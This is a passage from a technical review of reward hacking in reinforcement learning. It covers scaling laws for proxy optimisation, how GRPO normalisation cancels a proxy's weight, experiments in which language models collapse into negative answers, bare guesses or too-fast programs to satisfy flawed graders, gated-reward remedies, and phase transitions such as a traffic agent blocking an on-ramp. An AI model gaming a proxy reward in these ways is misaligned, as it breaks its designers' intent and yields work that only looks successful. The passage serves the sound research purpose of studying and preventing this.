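Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its start, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

Whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the data or the KL budget, sets the limit.

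Their model treats every possible answer as having a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p, and the policy chooses among the admissible ones. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so on average it earns the mean. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, an inequality from information theory shows that a policy K nats away from the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. Given the data, an answer that appears in no comparison has an expected value equal to the mean. The policy can therefore do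 no better than to pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A simple procedure comes close to the bound. It takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers. For each prompt, it draws a random group of up to e^K admissible answers from this set and chooses the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. Because the ranking covers only about √(2M) answers, the log M in the upper bound is replaced by roughly half of log M, so the procedure's gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √2 when data is the limit. The gain grows at the same order when the labels are noisy.

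The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this law, gains from more data come slowly, because doubling √(log M) requires raising M to its fourth power.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the peak average gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They repeated the test by reweighting the sampled answers by exp(reward/b), which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak height (R²). For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, the figure was 99.2%, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57%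 for a line in M.

The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. A line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% in the same setting. With noisy labels, the square-root form explained about 95% to 96%, and plain log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the datasets ranged from 2 prompts to 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a wider variety of prompts.

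These fits describe the height of the peak, but a critical weight depends on its location, which is the larger gap for predicting the onset of hacking. The theorem sets a ceiling that stays flat once K passes log(1 + 2pM), so it does not include a decline either. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder does not lower the expected true reward. A fall after the peak must therefore come from a worse proxy.

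### From KL divergence to proxy weight

None of these experiments varied the proxy weight in a mixture, but under certain assumptions a point on the curve corresponds to a weight. Suppose that training maximises w × proxy return − b × KL, with no true reward in the mixture, and that the starting model's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying each output's probability by exp[(w/b) × proxy score], as the best policy does, then raises the average score by wσ²/b and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the square of the shift divided by 2σ², which gives

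KL = w²σ²/(2b²), and so d = wσ/(√2 × b)

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the same divergence for normally distributed rewards, with a single penalty strength in place of b/w. The distance is proportional to the weight. Setting d to α/(2β), the best-of-N peak, gives

peak weight = αb/(√2 × βσ)

With the earlier coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and with σ = 1 and b = 0.1, true reward peaks at w = 0.28. The table adds a reinforcement learning curve with coefficients (α of about 0.85 and β = 0.5) chosen to give it the same peak. All of these numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

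| Proxy weight | KL (nats) | True gain, best-of-N curve | True gain, reinforcement learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.28 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.57 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 32 | −2.34 | −0.11 |

Doubling the peak weight wipes out the entire gain under the quadratic, best-of-N form, whatever the coefficients are, but leaves 61% of it under the reinforcement learning form. But the two curves are close together between weights of 0.2 and 0.4, where a designer would probably collect data, and Rafailov and colleagues could not distinguish the two forms by how well they fit. Measurements near the peak can therefore locate it fairly well without showing how much of the gain would be lost by overshooting.

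The penalty matters as much as the weight. Doubling b to 0.2 moves the peak weight to 0.57. If b is above about 0.35, even a pure proxy would not reach the peak.

The data law can also be expressed as a weight by setting KL to log(pM), which gives w = (b/σ)√(2 log(pM)). If p is 1 and b and σ are as before, the suggested weight rises from 0.36 with 600 comparisons to 0.50 with 300,000. If p is 0.01, it rises from 0.19 to 0.40 over the same range. Nobody knows the right p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for showing how slowly the safe weight grows than for choosing a weight.

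The translation also assumes that training finds the best policy for its objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the highest reward theoretically possible at each KL, on one summarisation task and one safety task. Best-of-N came close to the limit, but PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it at every KL tested. A trained model may therefore end up at a different point from the one the formula gives for its weight. In a run with no penalty, like most of Gao's, b is zero and the formula gives no finite distance. How far the policy moves then depends on the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the step count in such runs, so d is roughly proportional to training time.

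If the true and proxy rewards were jointly normal and positively correlated, true reward would rise linearly with w and never peak. The decline in the table comes entirely from the fitted β.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method requires neither normally distributed scores nor a fitted curve. They prove that the best policy's gain in true reward equals a covariance across the starting model's outputs. In terms of the proxy weight, this is the covariance between an output's true reward and exp[(w/b) × proxy score] divided by its average. A designer who can score a sample of outputs on both rewards could therefore estimate the gain at every weight before any training. The researchers tested the estimator using the same reward as both proxy and true reward, but not with a flawed proxy. The estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly when the penalty was weak.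 The estimator would miss any hack too rare to appear in the sample, a problem similar to the one the exchange-rate view has with unknown hacks.

### When the curve does not carry over

The coefficients apply to one combination of proxy, data, starting model and training method, and measurements that need less compute do not seem to be a substitute for refitting them when that combination changes. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. But Rafailov and colleagues later found that, for models of a given size, the accuracy of the implicit reward model was not clearly related to the quality of the final policy.

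Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories and then used them to train writer models. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge.

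The curve is smooth partly because it averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. As the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95, the gold score fell and then recovered, unlike the fitted curve. Both formulas have a single peak when their coefficients are positive, but this does not show that true return can have only one. A later section discusses that question, using a theorem from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) and the problem of heavy-tailed errors.

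The proxies in all these studies are also learned models of preference, whose errors are spread over many answers and grow gradually as the policy moves. A loophole in a test is different, because an output either uses it or doesn't. In the earlier example, where a hack scores one proxy point more than an honest answer but starts out a thousand times rarer, the hack rate is 0.7% when w/b is 2, 10% when it is 4.7 and 90% when it is 9.1. A designer who measured only up to w/b = 2 would see almost no harm and have little basis for fitting a β. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that more capable models might manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the resulting sudden changes in behaviour could break the trends.

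## The view that a lower weight delays hacking without preventing it

The main evidence that a lower weight only delays hacking comes from Li and colleagues, who varied the proxy weight itself and used loopholes that an output either exploits or doesn't.

Their true reward is correctness, and their proxy is an easier reward added to it, such as a bonus for short answers. The problem comes from adding an easy reward to a hard one, so it can arise even if the proxy isn't faulty and the designer wants short answers.

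### An easy reward beside a hard one

The theory concerns a single prompt and an agent with three actions. The agent can do nothing useful and earn nothing, hack, or honestly attempt the task. With probability η, a hack or an honest attempt earns both rewards. Otherwise, a hack earns only the proxy reward, while an honest attempt earns the true reward with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time. A low ρ means the task is hard.

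An output that satisfies both rewards earns (1 − w) + w = 1, so the expected training rewards are

hack: η + (1 − η) × w

honest attempt: η + (1 − η) × ρ(1 − w)

The hack yields more reward when w > ρ(1 − w), or equivalently when w/(1 − w) > ρ. This is the exchange-rate formula for an agent that gives up ρ units of true reward to gain one unit of proxy reward. At w = 0.1, the hack yields more reward on tasks that honest work solves less than about 11% of the time, and at w = 0.01 that threshold falls to about 1%.

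With equal weights, the hack earns a higher average reward unless honest work always succeeds. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges on the hack from any starting policy if η and ρ are both below 1. Their theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards symmetrically and gives more for satisfying one than neither. It describes the average update and ignores sampling noise.

The proof compares the hack and the honest attempt using the same two random draws, one deciding whether the output satisfies both rewards and the other whether honest work succeeds. The hack's reward is then never lower than the honest attempt's, and is sometimes higher. With the rest of the group held fixed, an output's GRPO score never falls as its own reward rises, so the hack has the higher average score under any current policy. Because the scores in a group sum to zero, the hack's average score is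 positive and the average score for doing nothing is negative. Over enough updates, the hack displaces both the honest attempt and doing nothing.

The hack can take a long time to dominate. The average push on each action is its probability multiplied by its average score, so honest attempts that are already common can gain ground first. In one calculation with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the policy starts with 45% honest attempts and 5% hacks. Honest attempts become more common at first, but the hack reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. The expected true return rises and then falls towards 0.10, compared with 0.91 for a fully honest policy. In another calculation, with ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and a policy that starts with 1% hacks, the hack takes over after about a million updates.

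The theorem does not extend to every weighted sum. When the weights differ, honest work can earn the higher reward, and the proof no longer applies.

### How GRPO cancels the weight

Judged by expected reward, a low weight should protect all but the hardest tasks. GRPO weakens that protection because it divides the scores in each group by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that one output in a group of eight hacks and earns w, while the other seven fail and earn nothing. The mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the hack scores

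(w − w/8) ÷ (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight cancels, so the hack is reinforced as strongly at w = 0.001 as at w = 0.5. With K hacks and n − K failures, each hack scores √((n − K)/K), regardless of the weight.

The weight still matters when the group contains a correct answer. If one of the seven failures becomes an honest success, the rewards at w = 0.1 are 0.9, 0.1 and six zeros. The correct answer then scores +2.63 and the hack −0.08. At w = 0.5, both would score +1.73. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a reward based on agreement between answers. The weight on an extra reward roughly cancels when all answers in a group agree, but generally does not when they disagree.

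Groups without a correct answer are common at the start of training on hard problems. The smaller model in Li and colleagues' experiments initially solved 6.8% of held-out problems per attempt. If every problem had that success rate, 57% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. The share is higher if some problems are harder than others.

Li and colleagues calculated the boundary for groups of eight outputs when no output can satisfy both rewards (η = 0). The table gives their results as the proxy weight below which honest work prevails over hacking.

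| Honest success rate (ρ) | Expected reward alone | GRPO, starting with 85% honest attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0 |

The calculation stopped at w = 0.5, so 0.50 means honest work won at every lower weight. A zero means the hack won even when its weight was a thousandth of the true reward's, which happened from both starting policies at ρ = 0.2 and below.

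On easy tasks, GRPO is therefore less likely to lead to hacking than maximising expected reward. In a group of seven correct answers and one hack, the hack scores −√7 even if it earns only slightly less than the others, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward in either direction. On hard tasks GRPO is more likely to lead to hacking, and the outcome also depends on the starting policy.

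These results allow a critical weight for any one prompt of moderate difficulty, but within the model they rule out a single safe weight for a training set that includes very hard prompts. The model holds ρ fixed and treats each prompt separately. A real language model gets better at the task during training, which could move a prompt to the safe side of the boundary, but it can also apply a hack learned on hard prompts to easy ones.

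### What happened at each weight

Li and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, without a KL penalty in the main runs. One proxy rewarded answers under 200 tokens, and some correct solutions are that short. The other rewarded any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grader. The correct answer is negative on only about 5% of the problems, so this proxy almost always conflicts with the reward for correct answers.

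Li and colleagues varied w between 0.1 and 0.5, using the smaller model and the negative-answer proxy. At every weight, the model ended up answering negatively nearly 100% of the time, and its accuracy fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.31 when trained on correctness alone. Smaller weights delayed the collapse. They show this delay in training curves but do not fit a relation between weight and onset step, and their definition of collapse has no numerical threshold.

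They also compared w = 0.1 with equal weights, using both models and both proxies. The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
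| Equal weights (w = 0.5) | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |

Three of the four runs at w = 0.1 collapsed. With the brevity bonus, the 4B model's answers shrank to an average of 9 tokens, just enough for a bare guess, compared with 310 tokens after training on correctness alone. Its pass@4 of 0.213 is still well above the starting model's 0.076, so this run would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares a policy with its reference. However, the starting model is a weak baseline because the 512-token limit probably cut off many of its answers, which averaged 497 tokens.

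The collapse at equal weights also occurred outside mathematics and in models other than Qwen. Both Llama models that Li and colleagues tested collapsed with the negative-answer proxy. On programming problems, the proxy rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct solution did. During training, pass@4 fell from 0.176 to 0.000 for the 1.7B model and from 0.459 to 0.108 for the 4B model. In the mathematics runs, a KL penalty of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and a penalty of 1 left accuracy close to its starting value.

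### Collapse below the break-even weight

The exchange-rate formula, applied to the finished policies, would not have predicted the collapses at w = 0.1. After training on correctness alone, the 1.7B model had an accuracy of 0.310 and gave negative answers 3.6% of the time. The model trained with the negative-answer proxy at w = 0.1 had an accuracy of 0.027 and gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. Moving from the first policy to the second loses 0.283 of true return and gains 0.963 of proxy return, so the break-even weight is about 0.23, above the 0.1 used in training.

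Training settled on collapsed policies that earn less training reward than correctness-only policies would. At w = 0.1, the collapsed policy earns 0.12, while the correctness-only policy would earn 0.28. In the two collapsed brevity runs, the smaller model earned 0.24 and the larger earned 0.28, while their correctness-only policies would have earned 0.29 and 0.47. A policy that hacked only on problems it could not solve would earn still more training reward and lose almost no true return.

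This is strong evidence that the learned policy can switch to hacking at a far lower weight than the best policy does. A plausible explanation is the difference in rewards at the start of training. At w = 0.1, a hack gets a reward of at least 0.1, whereas an honest attempt by the untrained 1.7B model gets only about 0.06 on average. Hacking therefore gets more reward until the model improves at mathematics, and GRPO can magnify that advantage.

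One comparison method adjusted the weight during training. Its reward was correctness plus ν × the proxy, with ν starting at 0.5 and changing to keep the share of outputs that satisfied the proxy near one half. Once the hack rate exceeded one half, ν fell to zero within about twenty steps, leaving only the correctness reward. The runs still ended with 99.9% negative answers for the 1.7B model and 91.9% for the 4B model. By then, most groups probably contained only wrong answers, which all receive zero reward and so provide no learning signal for GRPO. A weight low enough to prevent hacking from the start may therefore fail to reverse it once it dominates.

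### Safe or merely slow

The 4B model trained with the negative-answer proxy at w = 0.1 is the main exception. Its pass@4 was 0.616, close to the 0.634 from training on correctness alone, and it gave negative answers 4.1% of the time, compared with 3.9%. There is no sign in these final figures that a takeover had begun.

Hacking may still have appeared with more training. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the same proxy, weighted equally with correctness. Its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only model's for most of the run, then collapsed to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the correctness-only model. At least at equal weights, matching the correctness-only model for hundreds of steps doesn't prove that a run is safe.

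The 4B run may instead have been safe. A hack at w = 0.1 is worth a ninth of a correct answer, and the boundary calculation favours honest work at that ratio when the success rate is 0.3 and most attempts are already honest. After training, the 4B model's average accuracy was 0.49. Under another method, which removed the proxy from a random half of the groups and used equal weights in the rest, the 1.7B model again collapsed and the 4B model again stayed near the reference. Longer runs with several seeds could help distinguish the two explanations, though no finite run can prove that a takeover will never happen.

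There was no collapse at any weight in an earlier sweep. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on correctness plus a bonus for staying within 4,000 tokens. They fixed the coefficient on correctness at 1 and varied the coefficient on the bonus from 0.25 to 1, so w ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed between 67.8% and 68.8%, compared with 68.0% before training. On the AIME competition problems, accuracy was 53.3% at the lowest weight and 50.2% at the highest, down from 55.4% before training.

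The easier conflict probably explains much of the difference. The model was already good at mathematics and could fit correct solutions within 4,000 tokens, so an honest answer usually earned both rewards. Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens was well below the 328 that their 1.7B model averaged after training on correctness alone. But even the milder limit may have reduced correctness later in training. In a smaller 1.5B model trained with GRPO at equal weights, Liu and colleagues found that correctness began to decline after about 400 of 500 steps.

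### A test at much smaller weights

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides independent evidence that the weight can cancel out. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. They also received an extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. An agent can score well on prediction by staying in familiar surroundings and never finishing the task.

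Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. With task success rescaled from 10 to 1, these are proxy weights of about 0.001 to 0.01. All three runs collapsed, with success rates of 0% or 1% at the end of training, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. In groups where every attempt had failed, the largest scores were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend across the tenfold range of coefficients. (GRPO pooled every step of every attempt here, which allows larger scores than a group of eight outputs does.)

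Removing the division by the standard deviation restored success to 51.6%. Keeping the division but dropping groups in which every attempt failed gave a success rate of 39.6%. Both results support the cancellation as the cause, although most of Wang's comparisons use a single seed. The cancellation occurs only when the prediction reward accounts for most of the variation within a failed group, and a penalty for invalid actions also contributed some variation.

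Wang's runs do not show the delay that Li and colleagues found, since the timing of the collapse varied across coefficients no more than chance would explain. The two results may be compatible. At weights between 0.1 and 0.5, the weight noticeably changes the scores in groups that contain a correct answer. At weights below 0.01, it barely changes those scores, so nearly all the pressure to hack comes from failed groups, where the weight cancels out. If this is right, lowering the weight delays the onset of hacking only up to a point.

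In Wang's experiments, the timing of the prediction reward's removal mattered more than the size of its coefficient. When the coefficient was lowered slowly to zero, success began to fall before the prediction reward was gone, and it did not recover over roughly 30 more steps with almost no prediction reward. When the coefficient reached zero before the decline began, the agent finished at 40.1% success. Delaying hacking is therefore useful if the designer removes the proxy before success starts to fall.

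Removing the division by the standard deviation does not make every weight safe either. Li and colleagues tested this variant, Dr.GRPO, only with equal weights, and it collapsed in every mathematics run on the two smaller Qwen models, as their theorem predicts. In their model of unequal weights, Dr.GRPO switches at w/(1 − w) = ρ, so it would restore the exchange-rate threshold. The change can also harm learning. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the division never learned the required output format.

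### Paying the proxy only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' remedy changes when the proxy pays. Their gated reward is

correctness × (1 + g × proxy) ÷ (1 + g)

where correctness and the proxy are each 0 or 1, and g sets the size of the bonus. With g = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it satisfies the proxy, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct answer that also satisfies the proxy earns 1. A wrong hack always earns the lowest reward in its group, so its GRPO score is never positive. In a group with no correct answers, every reward is zero and there is nothing for the division to magnify. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, training then converges on honest work for every positive g, as long as honest work sometimes succeeds.

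With g = 1 and the negative-answer proxy, the gated reward gave a pass@4 of 0.494 for the 1.7B model and 0.632 for the 4B model, about the same as correctness alone. With the brevity bonus, the figures were 0.453 and 0.581, a loss of 3 to 5 percentage points, and answers were 33% and 44% shorter. Accuracy on the smaller model stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as g varied from 0.25 to 4, so a sixteenfold change in the bonus did little harm once wrong answers could no longer receive it. But correct answers must still be rewarded when they don't qualify for the bonus. A rule that gave a reward only when an answer was both correct and negative lowered pass@4 to 0.387 for the 1.7B model and 0.051 for the 4B model.

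Gating also made the effect of the weight more predictable in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Without a gate, the share of AIME answers over the length limit varied between 2% and 5%, with no consistent trend as the weight changed. When only correct answers could earn the length bonus, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised that share from 29% to 51%, and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.8%. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also proposes rewards that only correct answers can earn, after finding that length penalties under GRPO can make both answer length and accuracy drop suddenly.

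The gate does not remove the cancellation in groups where every answer is correct. *CONCUR* (2026) gives an example with eight correct answers and a method that standardises each reward separately. Seven answers have the same proxy score and one scores slightly lower. The lower one receives a standardised score of −2.47 however small the difference is, so the proxy alone determines the ranking. This need not make answers wrong, but it can push a model towards ever shorter solutions on problems it already solves, and it may explain some of the accuracy loss in Li and colleagues' gated models.

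A gate also requires the designer to know which reward to trust. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. This method chose correctness in every setting they tested, where the proxies moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did. It assumes that at least one of the rewards has no easy shortcut. The gate also needs that reward for every training answer, so it can't be used when the proxy is the entire reward.

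## The view that onset is abrupt and differs between environments

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the 1.7B model collapsed on the negative-answer proxy at w = 0.1, but the 4B model did not. Defenders of the abrupt-onset view expect such differences because they think true return can collapse with little warning, at a point that has to be found separately for each environment and agent.

### Nine proxies in four environments

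Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic comparison across environments. Their agents controlled self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, set social-distancing rules during a simulated COVID-19 outbreak, gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers built nine proxies, trained agents on each and measured true reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment, but kept each proxy fixed, so the experiments varied capability and not proxy weight.

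| Environment | Proxy | What is wrong with it | True reward fell | Sudden transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises health costs too little | Weight | No | No |
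| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden falls phase transitions, meaning that the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively above some level of capability.

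### How larger networks came to block the on-ramp

The clearest case is the blocked on-ramp described earlier, where average speed was the proxy for short commutes. Whether the agent blocked the ramp depended on the size of its network. A car merging onto the motorway slows the cars behind it a little. Agents with small networks merged anyway, while agents with larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp. Because the motorway cars greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, this raised the average speed even though the average commute got longer.

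Hypothetical speeds show why stopping on the ramp can score higher than merging. Suppose 20 motorway cars travel at 25 metres per second if nobody merges, and one merging car brings all 21 down to 23. Stopping on the ramp gives an average speed of (20 × 25 + 0)/21, or 23.8, so the hack scores higher on the proxy. With only 10 motorway cars, stopping gives 22.7, and merging scores higher if it still gives 23. The hack scores higher once there are at least 12 motorway cars, so the same proxy could be safe on a quiet road and hackable on a busy one.

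This calculation does not depend on network size. If blocking the ramp gives a higher average speed, it does so for every agent, and the small networks presumably merged because they had not found the better policy or could not represent it. The exchange-rate proof assumes that the same policies are available throughout, so it does not apply when capability changes which ones an agent can use.

Behaviour changed differently in each of the other environments. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it would be politically damaging because the public would see strict rules and few signs of infection. The agents treating diabetes got worse without a sudden transition. Their true reward was the patient's total expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used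 more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting did no harm. Agents with more parameters flew better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting or playing.

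Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they let the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, true reward fell while proxy reward stayed roughly constant. More testing in the COVID-19 simulation, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. The proxy reward alone would not have revealed the decline in either case. However, more capable agents do not always do more damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) preregistered the prediction that damage from a flawed checker would rise with the policy's competence. The results refuted this, though the experiment used only two seeds.

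### Wrong weights and wrong measures

Four of the nine proxies contain the right goals with the wrong relative weights, and only one of these lowered true reward. Four of the other five, which measure the wrong thing or measure it in too small an area, lowered it. With so few proxies, this is weak evidence that getting the weights slightly wrong may be fairly safe. Scattering the five harmful results at random among the nine proxies would produce a split at least this favourable to the misweighted ones about one time in six.

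There is also a reason to expect the split. Suppose the true reward is −(commute time) − a × acceleration, and the proxy uses a smaller penalty, a′. Then

misweighted proxy = true reward + (a − a′) × acceleration

This is the "true + λ × proxy" form from earlier, where acceleration is wrongly rewarded and λ = a − a′. If a is 1 and a′ is 0.5, λ is 0.5 and w is 1/3. Each misweighted proxy is therefore one point on a weight sweep, and it may appear harmless only because its weight is below the critical value. Replacing commute time with speed, by contrast, removes commute time from the reward. Pan and colleagues tested each misweighting at a fixed strength, so their results do not locate a critical weight for any of them.

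Whether a misweighting counts as harmless also depends on what the experiment varies. The summary table lists no harm from the misweighted Riverraid proxy as networks grow. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on such a proxy for longer, true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. If that case counts as harmful, then two of the four misweightings are harmful instead of one.

The traffic results may contain a similar conflict. For a separate test of hacking detectors, one of the researchers labelled as problematic seven of ten policies trained on a misweighted proxy in the merging environment. The proxy was probably the one that penalises acceleration too little, which the summary table lists as harmless. But the labels rank policies against one another by true reward, so some of the seven may have driven poorly without hacking the proxy.

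### Why a positive correlation did not help

Hacking occurred even where the proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation to check whether the harmful proxies were bad choices to begin with. They used 30 runs each of a policy from the first 1% of training and the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training than before but usually still high. Of the environments they tested, only the merging task with speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

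The correlation was somewhat useful, since pairs of rewards with a very high correlation showed no hacking and those with a negative correlation showed the most. But it measures how the two rewards vary together within one policy's existing behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed in the same simulator that, among ordinary drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. Ordinary drivers almost never park on the ramp, so their driving gives almost no evidence about what happens when someone does.

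Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep machine learning safe, because the trend before a transition gives little sign of what follows. They also tried to detect hacking policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, and the results varied between environments. One detector ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic simulation with a lane bottleneck, but only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, in the COVID-19 simulation.

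### Does a safe weight carry over to another task?

There is a theoretical reason to doubt it. *IncentRL* studies a reward with a penalty added at strength β and proves that the best policy stays the same if

β < (1 − γ) × Δ ÷ C

Here Δ is the smallest loss of true return from taking a wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards, C is the largest penalty on a single step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. In the paper's one-step example, Δ is 1, C is ln 4 and γ is 0, which gives a limit of 0.72 on β, and the best action switches exactly at that limit. With γ = 0.99 and the same Δ and C, the guaranteed limit drops to 0.0072. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger β may also be safe. All three quantities are properties of the environment, so a designer who reuses a coefficient on a new task has no reason to expect them to stay the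 same.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) gives an example with a language model. Murphy and Saenz used GRPO to train a medical model with 4 billion parameters to ask about a simulated patient and then choose a treatment. The true reward was the value of the treatment minus 0.03 for each question. During training, they added λ times the reduction in uncertainty about the patient's condition, a proxy for asking useful questions. They tried several values of λ on a task that involved adjusting the dose of a blood thinner.

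| λ | Proxy weight | Questions per case | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 2.76 | −0.022 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The ideal policy asks 3.0 questions on these cases. Murphy and Saenz therefore judge a coefficient of 0.03 too weak, 0.1 about right and 0.2 too strong, and they call the credit "a task-specific control parameter". A coefficient of 0.2 produced too many questions here but too few on the diagnosis task, where the model averaged 2.1 and the ideal was about 3.9. True return on that task rose from 0.285 without the credit to 0.313 with it, averaged over three seeds.

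Murphy and Saenz base their verdicts on the number of questions the model asked, but ranking the λ values by true return gives a different order. On the dosing task, true return was highest at λ = 0.03 and was already below the untrained model's at 0.1. The differences are small and come from one seed and 60 cases, but the fall at 0.2 looks like ordinary reward hacking, with the model collecting credit for information that did not improve its decisions enough to offset the cost of asking. Murphy and Saenz would object that the high scores at low λ came from an aggressive policy that usually asked one question and guessed.

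Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, seem at first to show the opposite. They gave game-playing agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, with a coefficient of 0.03 in all three environments. At 0.1, both agents they tried had a success rate of zero, compared with just over 0.2 at 0.03 after the same amount of training. However, they ran only one seed per agent at 0.1 and stopped those runs after a quarter of the usual training.

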